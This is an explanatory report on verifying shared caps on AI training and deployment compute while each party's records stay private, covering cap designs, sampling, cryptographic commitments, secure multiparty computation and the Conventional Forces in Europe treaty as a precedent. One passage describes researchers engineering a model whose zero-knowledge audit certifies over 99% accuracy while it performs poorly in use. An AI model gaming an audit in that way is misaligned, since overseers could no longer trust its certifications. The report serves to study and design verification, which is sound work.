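# Verifying a Shared Limit on AI Compute or Deployment When Each Party's Data Stays Private

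## What a shared limit requires a verifier to establish

An aggregate cap on AI limits what several companies or states do together. In a given period, say a quarter, party number i uses some amount x_i, and the parties comply as long as the amounts add up to no more than a ceiling C:

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \le C$$

The amounts can measure training, the computing that produces a model, or deployment, the computing that runs a finished model for its users. Some proponents of a cap want to slow the arrival of systems they consider dangerous, while Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want lower emissions and more room for small companies. If every party published its x_i, anyone could add them up. Verification is difficult when the parties will not show one another their records, because a verifier, such as an auditor, a rival state or an international body, must still decide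 whether the sum is under the ceiling.

As of early December 2026, no aggregate cap on AI compute or deployment appears to be in force anywhere. The EU's AI Act sets thresholds on the training compute of a single model, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, points out. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord in September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the signatories have since set for hiring auditors, forming safety teams and holding board reviews, but no limit on compute. There are many proposals, however. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing AI, and several slowdown plans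 that include numbers have followed.

### Three forms of cap

Suppose five labs share a cap of 100 million chip-hours a quarter, where a chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. They use 30, 25, 20, 12 and 8 million, for a total of 95 million. These figures are invented and unrealistically small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five developers that add up to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Running around the clock, those chips would supply about 13 billion chip-hours a quarter, about 140 times the example's total.

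A cap on the total limits only the sum, so the largest lab may go from 30 million to 35 million if the others stay where they are. For training, the rule might be that the five labs together use at most 100 million chip-hours a quarter. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes a scenario called Plan A, in which countries instead cap their total production of computing hardware, and companies buy and trade permits to build it. For deployment, Bornstein and Bedi propose a yearly cap, with tradable allowances, on the operations that companies use to run their models, but not to train them.

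Individual quotas give each party its own ceiling, and the ceilings add up to C. The five labs might accept training quotas of 32, 26, 21, 13 and 8 million chip-hours. Five states might do the same for deployment, each agreeing to a maximum number of chips that serve users. The verifier never has to compute the parties' total use, because the total cannot exceed C if each party stays within its quota. But quotas are inflexible, since the smallest lab cannot use what the largest leaves over, and they reveal roughly how big each party is. A US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, came close to this form. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule capped exports of computing hardware to a middle tier of countries, regardless of what those countries then did with the chips.

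A share cap limits the fraction of each party's compute that goes to one purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap on capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable, including training. A share cap on deployment could limit how much a lab's staff use its own models to, say, a tenth of the lab's chip-hours. Some proposals set a floor instead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves at most 30% for everything else.

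A share cap doesn't limit the absolute amount of compute a party uses, even for the restricted purpose. In the example, a 15% cap on 95 million chip-hours allows the five labs 14.25 million chip-hours of capabilities research. If every lab doubles its fleet, the allowance doubles to 28.5 million and every lab still complies. A dishonest party can cheat a cap on total compute by understating its use, but under a share cap it can also overstate its total, which makes the restricted fraction look smaller. The parties also have to agree on what the restricted purpose is. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts would apply in much the same way even when companies relabel their work to escape it. That is a demanding standard, and a cap on total compute doesn't require it.

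The word "cap" can also mean a ceiling on individual AI systems. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also uses thresholds to limit the scale of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" on measures such as how well a model predicts text, which each lab would adopt individually. None of these proposals limits the total across systems, so a company could train a hundred models just under the threshold.

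### The four questions

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into two tasks: confirming that a party's declared uses of compute are what it claims, and confirming that it has no undeclared uses. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the job of company auditors the same way. Adding up figures from several parties that keep their data private creates two more problems, so four questions apply to each case below.

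The verifier must establish that the declarations are true. The lab that declares 30 million chip-hours may have logged a job of 8 million as a job of 2 million. Its real use would then be 36 million, which brings the real total to 101 million and breaks the cap. The job is on the list, so a verifier who selects and examines it might notice the understatement.

The verifier also has to establish that the list of jobs is complete. The same lab could log every job correctly but leave out a data center that used 6 million chip-hours. Its true total would again be 101 million, but every entry on the list would be correct, so the verifier would have to look elsewhere for the missing use. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into accounting for all the use of known data centers and ruling out hidden ones (or large scattered collections of chips). Even a complete list would leave out the compute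 of companies that never signed the agreement, and a lab could stay under its cap by buying services from one of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, so the five developers above probably used well under half.

*Is the total right?* True and complete declarations can still add up to the wrong number. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. The total will be too high if both the lab and the chip's owner declare a rented chip, and too low if each leaves it to the other. Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers, and the choice of whether to count that compute as the lab's may shift the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The headroom in the example is 5%, so a disagreement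 over what to count could decide whether the labs are in compliance.

Checking a shared limit can reveal private information. If the verifier publishes the total of 95 million, the largest lab, which used 30 million, learns that the other four used 65 million between them, and any four labs that pool their figures can work out the fifth's exactly. If the verifier announces only that the total is under 100 million, the largest lab learns that the others used less than 70 million, which it may well have guessed. An auditor who opens a job's record to check that it is true may also see the job's code, data and purpose.

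### Why the records stay private

Companies most often keep data private to protect trade secrets. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that they fear losing the core insights behind their competitive advantage. When the independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Companies also withhold commercial terms. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing omitted its contracts for buying computing power and did not disclose how much it pays each of its main cloud partners.

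Sharing data with a verifier also raises security concerns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as the location or number of chips can reveal other sensitive information. For states, the risks extend to defense because the same chips can run a customer-service model or a military one. A log of what ran where could therefore show a rival government what the armed forces are working on. Harack adds that states fear rivals will find and exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

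Companies do publish some figures about their compute. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. But the companies chose which figures to release, and outsiders can't estimate the rest very precisely. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and estimates that imprecise can't distinguish a total of 95 from a total of 105.

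### Units and tools

Chip-hours measure how long chips ran, while operations measure how much arithmetic they did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the conversion:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second, in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, an assumed figure, 95 million H100-hours come to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Chip-hours are easier to check, because a verifier can count chips and hours but usually has to take utilization from the operator. They still require a conversion rate between chips, because by Epoch AI's figures an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 equals about two-thirds of an hour on an H100. The parties also have to agree on the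 type of arithmetic. Bornstein and Bedi count in 16-bit numbers and rate the H100 at 133.8 trillion operations a second, about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's figure. Equal totals also don't mean equal progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that an operation spent on training a model to reason can add far more capability than one spent on the initial training on text.

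A *commitment* lets a party fix a figure now and reveal it later, or never. The party combines the figure with a long random number, runs both through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any data into a short code) and hands over the code. In practice, nobody can work back from the code to the figure, and the party cannot find a different figure that produces the same code. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose applying this to a whole data center in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on the data center's cables would hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A party can still commit to false data, but it cannot change that data after learning which records the auditor wants to see.

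A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In one common design, the verifier poses random challenges that the prover can keep answering correctly only if the statement holds, and the answers reveal nothing else about the secret. The lab that used 12 million chip-hours, under a quota of 13 million, could commit to its figure and prove that the figure is no more than 13 million without revealing it. But the proof covers only the committed figure, so it would also succeed if the lab had used 18 million chip-hours and committed to 12 million.

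An *attestation* is a chip's signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running, which ties a record to a physical device. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in the chip. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash, and the verifier checks the signature with a matching public key. The UN board describes a simpler device, a power meter that detects tampering and attests to its own readings, but it cannot attest to what the chips were computing. These attestations are reliable only if the key stays secret and the device stays intact. Harack thinks confidential computing, an existing chip feature that uses attestation, is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it to hold up if the United States or China seriously tried to defeat it.

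### How many records to check

A large lab runs far too many jobs for anyone to examine them all, so the verifier draws a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If a fraction f of the records is wrong, a verifier needs about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record. That means 59 checks when f is 5% and 299 when f is 1%. Sampling is attractive here because the total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For example, 59 checks work as well on ten million records as on ten thousand. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company publish descriptions of a random sample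 of, say, 30 projects that it classes as something other than capabilities research. If 5% of the projects classed this way were misclassified, a sample of 30 would have about a 79% chance of including at least one of them.

The formula assumes that checking a false record reveals that it is false. This may require recomputation, in which the verifier reruns the declared job to see whether it gives the recorded result. The party must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will draw. If f is the fraction of records that are false, a lab that mislabels one enormous job among a thousand small ones has falsified 0.1% of its records, and 59 checks would find that job only about 6% of the time. Dean and Larsen avoid this by drawing projects in proportion to the compute each one used, so that f becomes the fraction of compute that the lab has mislabeled. No sampling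 method can find a job that was never listed, so a lab that leaves out a whole data center can pass any number of checks.

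## Adding up secret numbers: the Boston wage study

Employers in Greater Boston have been adding up their payrolls since 2015 without any of them showing its own figures to anyone else. They use secure multiparty computation, a family of protocols that lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. Labs under an aggregate cap could total their chip-hours the same way, and the calculation would be easier because it would add five numbers instead of tables from a hundred employers. But labs would have a stronger reason to lie than the employers did, because a lab that enters a low figure can run more chips than the cap allows.

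### How the employers combined their payrolls

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city's mayor and local employers, asks companies to sign a compact and contribute pay data every two years. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) report in *PETs in Practice* that employers feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared payrolls, and that at first nobody would hold the data because the outside organizations the council approached feared lawsuits. Removing the companies' names would not have helped much, because outsiders could easily re-identify publicly traded companies from their known headcounts and salary spending, as a Boston University team explains in the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018). The university offered a cryptographic protocol instead. Getting from the idea to the first use took two years, partly because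 the team had to persuade wary employers and partly because the software had to work for people with only a browser and a spreadsheet.

Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe the protocol. Employers contribute data, the university runs a server, and the council receives the result. Each employer fills in a table of total pay by gender and job category. For each entry d_i, the employer's browser picks a large random number m_i, called a mask, and sends the university only the sum of the two:

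$$r_i = d_i + m_i$$

The browser also encrypts the mask so that only the council can read it, and leaves the encrypted mask on the university's server. The university adds up the masked figures to get R. The council then downloads R and the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks, adds them up to get M, and subtracts:

$$R - M = \sum (d_i + m_i) - \sum m_i = \sum d_i$$

All of this arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach 2⁶⁴, as hours do on a clock. A masked figure is therefore equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the payroll, and the university learns nothing from it. The council sees the random masks and the total.

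The council turns such totals into averages. According to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), men at the participating employers earned an average of $114,368 in base pay and women $90,302, a gap of 21 cents on the dollar. The council also publishes gaps by race, job category and industry. About 40 employers took part in 2015 and 69 in 2016. The council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* lists 114 companies for 2017 and 134 for 2021, and the 2023 round had 103 organizations with 165,475 employees. The latest round, in 2025, covered 101 organizations and 125,000 employee records, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). The racial gap was 31 cents, and the gender gap was 12 cents, having shrunk partly because men's pay fell.

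Most of the problems that Lapets and colleagues mention were mundane, such as incompatible browsers, typing errors and trouble scheduling the sessions. Some employers insisted on non-disclosure agreements for their masked data, although it contained no meaningful information. The researchers think a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would protect employers better, because the university and the council could reconstruct every payroll by combining the masks and the masked figures. They expected both organizations to behave, since cheating would ruin their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. Those risks would not deter a rival state's intelligence service. The 2016 software also encrypted the masks with 1,024-bit RSA, a key length that US government standards had already phased out. That may be fine for a wage study, but it would be a poor choice for protecting secrets that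 a government might try to decrypt.

Errors are harder to fix when nobody can see the data. One wrong entry can ruin the total, so the software warns employers about suspicious figures before they submit, and they can resubmit until the session closes. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in a sister project, in which nine companies totaled their spending with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted numbers only up to 2³² − 1, about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was larger. The team converted everyone's hidden data to a bigger number range during the session, learning only that this company's figure was above the old limit.

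### Additive secret sharing among five labs

The Boston protocol splits each figure into two pieces, called shares, each held by a different organization. *Additive secret sharing* extends this to any number of holders. A party picks all but one of the shares at random, then chooses the last so that they add up to the secret.

Take the five labs from the previous section, which used 30, 25, 20, 12 and 8 million chip-hours. They agree on three servers and do their arithmetic modulo 1009. Lab A has to share the number 30. It picks 412 and 655 at random and computes the last share:

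$$30 - 412 - 655 = -1037 \equiv 981 \pmod{1009}$$

It sends one share to each server, and the other labs do the same with their own random numbers:

| Lab | Secret | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 412 | 655 | 981 |
| B | 25 | 137 | 804 | 93 |
| C | 20 | 760 | 291 | 987 |
| D | 12 | 58 | 433 | 530 |
| E | 8 | 925 | 376 | 725 |
| Sum modulo 1009 | 95 | 274 | 541 | 289 |

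Each server adds up the shares in its column and announces the sum. Anyone can then add the three sums:

$$274 + 541 + 289 = 1104 \equiv 95 \pmod{1009}$$

Server 1 learns nothing about Lab A from the number 412. Servers 1 and 2 learn nothing even if they collude, because each possible secret from 0 to 1008 fits 412 and 655 with exactly one third share, and all third shares are equally likely. All three servers would have to collude to recover the 30.

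The modulus must be larger than any total the labs could reach. If the labs had used 1,104 million chip-hours, the servers would still have announced 95. Real systems avoid this error by using an enormous modulus, which takes almost no extra computation.

The labs also have to agree on who runs the servers, and one option is to pick organizations with opposing interests. *Role-Based Ecosystem for the Design, Development, and Deployment* (Lapets, Dak Albab and colleagues, 2019) describes an Estonian system for detecting tax fraud in which the tax authority would run one server, a trade association another, and a government registry center the third. The tax authority never adopted it, because the system needed about ten days, instead of three, to process a month of data, and because the other two organizations would have seen how the authority scores companies for risk. Neither objection matters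 much for a cap, because the computation is one short sum and everyone already knows the formula.

Labs that trust nobody else can run the servers themselves. If five labs each run one server, the other four can learn nothing about Lab A's figure from their shares, even by pooling them, as long as Lab A keeps its own server secure. Lab A's figure can then leak only through the announced total. But any lab can block the result by withholding its column's sum, so the agreement would have to treat a missing sum as a violation.

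*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2012) proposed a similar arrangement for banks, which would use secure computation to total their risk exposures. Regulators and the public could then see how much risk the whole system carries, while each bank's positions stay secret. As with an aggregate cap, the participants would be competitors who might prefer to understate what they report.

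### Commitments that add up

Secret sharing leaves no public record of what each lab entered, so a lab could give the servers one figure and later show an auditor another. The hash commitments from the previous section would fix each lab's figure, but nobody can add hashes to check a total. For example, an auditor couldn't use the hashes of 30 and 25 to check that the two figures add up to 55.

A *Pedersen commitment*, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, solves this. It uses a mathematical group with a large prime number q of elements, and two elements of the group, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. To commit to a figure x, a lab picks a random number r and publishes

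$$C = g^{x} h^{r}$$

The commitment hides x completely, because for every other figure x′ there is some r′ that gives the same C. But the lab cannot find such a pair. If it could, it would have

$$g^{x} h^{r} = g^{x'} h^{r'} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log_g h = \frac{x - x'}{r' - r} \pmod q$$

and so would know which power of g equals h, which is the problem that everyone assumes to be infeasible.

Multiplying the commitments adds the figures inside them:

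$$C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_n = g^{\,x_1 + \dots + x_n}\; h^{\,r_1 + \dots + r_n}$$

For a cap, each lab would publish its C_i and split both x_i and r_i into shares, this time modulo q. The servers would announce the total of the figures, X = 95, and the total of the random numbers, R. Anyone could then check that g⁹⁵h^R equals the product of the five commitments. If Lab A had committed to 30 but given the servers shares of 20, the check would fail, but it would not identify Lab A. Each lab would also have to commit to every share separately, so that each server could check the shares it received and trace a mismatch to the lab that sent them.

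### Range proofs

Modular arithmetic lets a lab cheat, because a large number can act as a negative one. Modulo 1009, for example, 994 is the same as −15. Suppose the other four labs used a total of 110 million chip-hours. Even if Lab A reported zero, the total would exceed the cap. But if it entered 994, the total would come out as 95, which is under the cap. A single lab could therefore cancel out other labs' use as well as its own, so a group of labs planning to exceed the cap would need only one of them to enter a false number.

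A *range proof* prevents this. It is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed figure lies in a given interval, say from 0 to 127. The lab writes its figure in binary, with seven digits b_j that are each 0 or 1, and commits to each digit separately:

$$x = \sum_{j=0}^{6} 2^{j} b_j, \qquad C_j = g^{b_j} h^{s_j}$$

It picks the random numbers s_j so that they combine to r in the same way as the digits combine to x. Anyone can then check that the digits belong to the original commitment:

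$$\prod_{j=0}^{6} C_j^{\,2^{j}} = C$$

The lab must also prove that each b_j is 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, C_j is a power of h, and if it is 1, C_j divided by g is a power of h. The lab proves that it knows the exponent in one of these two cases without showing which. Seven such proofs establish that x is between 0 and 127. Newer methods, such as Bulletproofs, make the whole proof much shorter.

The labs can use a range proof on the total too. Dividing g¹⁰⁰ by the product of all their commitments gives a commitment to 100 − 95 = 5, the amount left under the cap. A proof that this number is not negative (and is too small to be a negative number that wrapped around to a large positive one) shows that the labs complied, without revealing the 95. The servers would have to construct this proof jointly, inside another secure computation, because none of them is allowed to know the total.

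### What the answer reveals

Secure computation hides the inputs, but parties can sometimes work them out from the result. If only Labs A and B shared a cap, Lab A could subtract its own 30 from a published total of 55 and learn that Lab B had used 25. Larger groups are safer, but labs that collude can still subtract their own figures from the total, and might then use outside estimates of the remaining labs' chips to guess how the rest divides. A change in membership can also reveal a lab's use. If Lab E left and the others' use stayed the same, the total would fall from 95 to 87, revealing that Lab E had used 8.

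The Boston study limits such leaks with minimum group sizes. The server does not compute a total for fewer than five employers. In 2023 the Boston Women's Workforce Council published figures for an industry only if it included at least eight companies, and in 2025 the minimum was five, according to *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it’s complicated* (2025). A minimum group size gives fairly weak protection when the members differ greatly in size, and eight healthcare companies supplied half of all the employee records in 2023. If one company is far larger than the rest of its group, the group's average is close to that company's own average. This limitation matters for frontier AI developers, which are few and unequal in size.

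Massachusetts now requires by law that employers with 100 or more staff submit pay data, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* reports that the state chose the university to build the system. The *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report & Dashboard* combines secure computation with differential privacy, which usually means adding random noise to published figures to hide how much each participant contributed. This works when thousands of employers each contribute a little, but it would not work for five labs with 5 million chip-hours of headroom. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), hiding whether a lab used 30 million chip-hours or none requires noise with a standard deviation of about 42 million, so the published total would be almost useless for checking compliance.

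A yes-or-no answer seems a better fit for a cap, since the verifier only needs to know whether the total is at most 100. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, but repeated questions with different caps quickly narrow down the total. Someone who knows that the total is a whole number from 0 to 127 can find it with seven questions. If the total is 95, asking about caps of 63, 95, 79, 87, 91, 93 and 94 would give the answers no, yes, no, no, no, no and no, which rule out every other number.

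A lab could run the same search by changing its own input. Boston's employers may correct their figures until the session closes, and this is harmless because the result comes out only afterward. If Lab A could resubmit after each yes-or-no answer, it could enter 35 and get a yes, then enter 36 and get a no, and conclude that the other four labs had used exactly 65. The agreement should therefore fix the cap in advance, close submissions before anyone computes the answer and allow one question per period. The Boston software already works roughly like this, since the council has to settle its questions before a session starts. In the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the university's team suggests that this restriction may be an advantage, because participants can see exactly what the computation will reveal before they agree to join. (Competition law may separately restrict which totals rival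 companies can publish.)

### False inputs

The methods so far check the sum and keep the inputs secret, but they do not show whether the declarations are true or complete, which are the first two of the four questions. If Lab A used more than 30 but entered 30, its shares would still add up to 30, its commitment would open correctly and its range proof would be valid. The servers would announce 95, and the check on the total would succeed. With the range proof, a lab can hide at most its own use, but a large lab's use may be several times the headroom.

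Lapets and colleagues state that the council must trust employers to submit valid data, and their protocol assumes that everyone follows the rules. Some protocols tolerate participants who break the rules, but they only ensure that the computation runs correctly on whatever data the participants enter. Trusting the employers is reasonable in Boston because they volunteered, no penalty depends on the result, and an employer that lied would mostly be spoiling a benchmark it wanted to use. The pay data also mirror what employers must report to the federal government, so an honest employer can copy figures it already has, while a dishonest one would have to submit figures that differ from its federal report. AI companies file no comparable public report of their chip-hours.

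Incomplete data also matter less in a wage study. A total from 11% of the chips would be useless for enforcing a cap, but the 2025 wage round covered only about 11% of employees in the metropolitan area, and its averages can still be informative if the participating employers are not too unusual. Comparisons between years are less reliable. The number of employee records fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2025, so part of the narrowing of the gender gap from 21 to 12 cents may reflect which employers took part. The council cautioned in its 2023 report that participants vary, so only high-level comparisons between years are possible.

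Commitments made early can at least stop a lab from rewriting its records later. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for auditing machine learning that uses secret data. Because a party could alter its data between the original computation and the audit, Arc checks that the data entering the audit match short commitments from the original training or prediction. It does this up to 10,000 times faster than the existing methods in the paper's comparison, and its commitments and proofs are up to a million times smaller. Under a compute cap, labs could similarly commit to each job's chip-hours when the job ends, and the quarterly computation would accept only figures that match those commitments. A lab that found itself over the limit late in the quarter could then no longer shrink the figures for earlier jobs, though it could still have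 logged false figures from the start.

A valid certificate can also cover less than an audit needs, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They examined schemes in which a company uses zero-knowledge proofs to show an auditor that a secret model has some property, such as accuracy or fairness. Many of these schemes certify only the model's performance on a fixed set of audit data. By engineering the training data, the researchers built a model that was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data of the same kind. The attack didn't require breaking any cryptography, because the valid proof covered only the audit data and not the model's behavior in use, which the auditor cared about. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions and a protocol design that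 they prove meets them.

An aggregate cap has the same kind of gap. The cryptography can prove that the committed figures add up to no more than 100, but not that the chips ran for no more than 100 million hours, which is what the verifier needs to know. Luck and colleagues could close their gap with a better protocol because the model and the test data are digital objects that a proof can cover. A lab's chips are physical, and a proof about numbers cannot show that a data center exists or how long its chips ran. The figures would have to come from something the lab does not control, such as an outside auditor or counters in the chips that sign their readings.

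## Shared ceilings for two alliances: the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

If five labs shared a cap of 100 million chip-hours and a secure computation returned a total of 104 million, they would know they had exceeded the cap, but not which lab was responsible. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO's 16 members and the Warsaw Pact's six signed in November 1990 to make a surprise attack harder, capped the tanks and other weapons each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its negotiators faced a similar problem, and they solved it by giving every state its own limit and having the states show one another nearly all their records. AI companies are unwilling to share their records in this way.

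### From two ceilings to 22 limits

The treaty's text, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the same ceilings for both groups in five categories of weapons. It also limits any single state to roughly a third of the two groups' combined total, so one state could hold about two-thirds of its own group's tanks. This summary of the national limits is based on a US government commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*.

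| Category | Ceiling for each group | Limit on any one state | Soviet limit, 1990 | Sum of the 16 western limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 | 19,142 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 29,822 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 | 18,286 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 6,662 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

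Only the individual states, not the two groups, were parties to the treaty. The commentary points out that a group ceiling alone could have made all the members liable for one member's extra tanks, with no clear way to tell which member was responsible. The treaty therefore required the members of each group to divide the ceiling among themselves and notify all the other parties of the result, so that each state answered only for its own limit. The eastern group assigned its whole ceiling, while the western group left 858 tanks unassigned.

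A state could raise its limit with 90 days' notice, but if the group's national limits already added up to its ceiling, another member had to lower its limit by the same amount. A state's unused allowance did not become available to other members. In the commentary's example, if the United States may hold 1,000 tanks but has only 500, Germany cannot claim the other 500 unless an ally agrees to lower its limit. These rules kept the national limits from adding up to more than the ceiling, so verifiers could check the states one at a time.

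### Declarations and inspections

Each state reported to every other party, including its own allies, much as nuclear powers have exchanged data on missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each state had to describe the structure of its forces every December 15, down to the brigade or regiment, with each unit's coordinates and its weapons by type. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10% or more during the year, the state had five days to report it. Turkey worried that published data would help terrorists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV*, so the parties agreed to work out safeguards that would keep sensitive information from outsiders but still let the other parties see it.

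The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* required each state to accept inspections in proportion to the number of units and sites it declared. The quota was 20% of that number in the first 120 days, 10% a year during the three years of reductions, 20% in the following 120 days and 15% a year after that. If a state had declared 100 units and falsified the figures for ten, 15 random inspections would have had about an 82% chance of reaching at least one of those ten. If it had falsified the figures for only one unit, the chance would have been 15%.

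Inspectors could also look for undeclared weapons by demanding a challenge inspection of any area of up to 65 square kilometers. A state could refuse, but it then had to provide all reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons covered by the treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* explains. Challenge inspections counted against the same quota as inspections of declared units, so each search for hidden weapons meant one fewer check of a declared unit.

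Under the quotas, allies could have used up one another's inspections with friendly visits, leaving fewer for the other side. The treaty banned this and limited a state to five inspections of any one ally per year. An AI agreement that limits how often auditors may visit a lab would need a similar rule, at least if the lab can choose some of the auditors.

### Disputes over what to count

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*. This was legal, but it left fewer weapons for the Soviet Union to destroy. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that it also left fewer sites that qualified for inspection, which surprised US officials. American officials at first suspected that the Soviet declaration was off by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, US intelligence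 had lowered its estimate to 2,000 to 3,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet Union also reassigned three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defense forces, and argued that the treaty no longer covered their weapons. But according to the US commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, the treaty counted every weapon of the five types in the area, whichever branch of the military held it, unless one of seven exceptions applied. US Secretary of State James Baker told his Soviet counterpart that only one of the 22 countries that had signed the treaty had changed the rules.

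The United States held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval and coastal weapons and make equivalent cuts elsewhere. The Soviet Union also promised to destroy 14,500 items east of the Urals, where NATO had no right to inspect and would have to rely on satellites. Russia inherited this promise but made slow progress and missed the December 1995 deadline, and the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*.

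AI labs could do the same things. Before a cap took effect, a lab could move chips to an affiliate that had not signed, and afterward it could relabel a training cluster as something the cap exempts. A baseline from before the negotiations began would make the first trick less useful. The second is harder to prevent, but it would help to count every chip unless the lab proves that it is exempt.

The treaty still led to large reductions. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the parties had destroyed, converted or otherwise taken out of service more than 19,200 tanks and 9,800 artillery pieces by November 1995, and that the total for all categories passed 58,000 items by May 1996. Clinton (1995) noted in *Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* that inspectors had already made thousands of visits.

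### When one party became eight

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty had taken effect. The treaty kept the old groups for counting, but the Soviet Union, which had a limit of 13,150 tanks, no longer existed. Eight of its successors met at Tashkent in May 1992 and divided the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) gives Russia 6,400 tanks, Ukraine 4,080, Belarus 1,800, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia 220 each, Moldova 210 and Kazakhstan none. In all five categories, including tanks, the quotas add up exactly to the Soviet limits.

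Accounting for the weapons themselves was much harder. In December 1992 the new states declared how many weapons they would eliminate, and their tank figures added up to 1,789 fewer than the Soviet Union had been required to eliminate. War and confusion over inventories explained part of the gap. Some tanks were also missing from every state's lists. Russia recorded the worn-out equipment its departing army left in the Caucasus as transferred to Armenia, but Armenia didn't report the same numbers. The parties discussed the discrepancy but could not resolve it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting for TLE Among the Successor States*.

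The same thing could happen to AI chips when a lab sells a data center, splits in two or ends a lease. An agreement could prevent it by keeping the old holder responsible until the new one has declared the chips.

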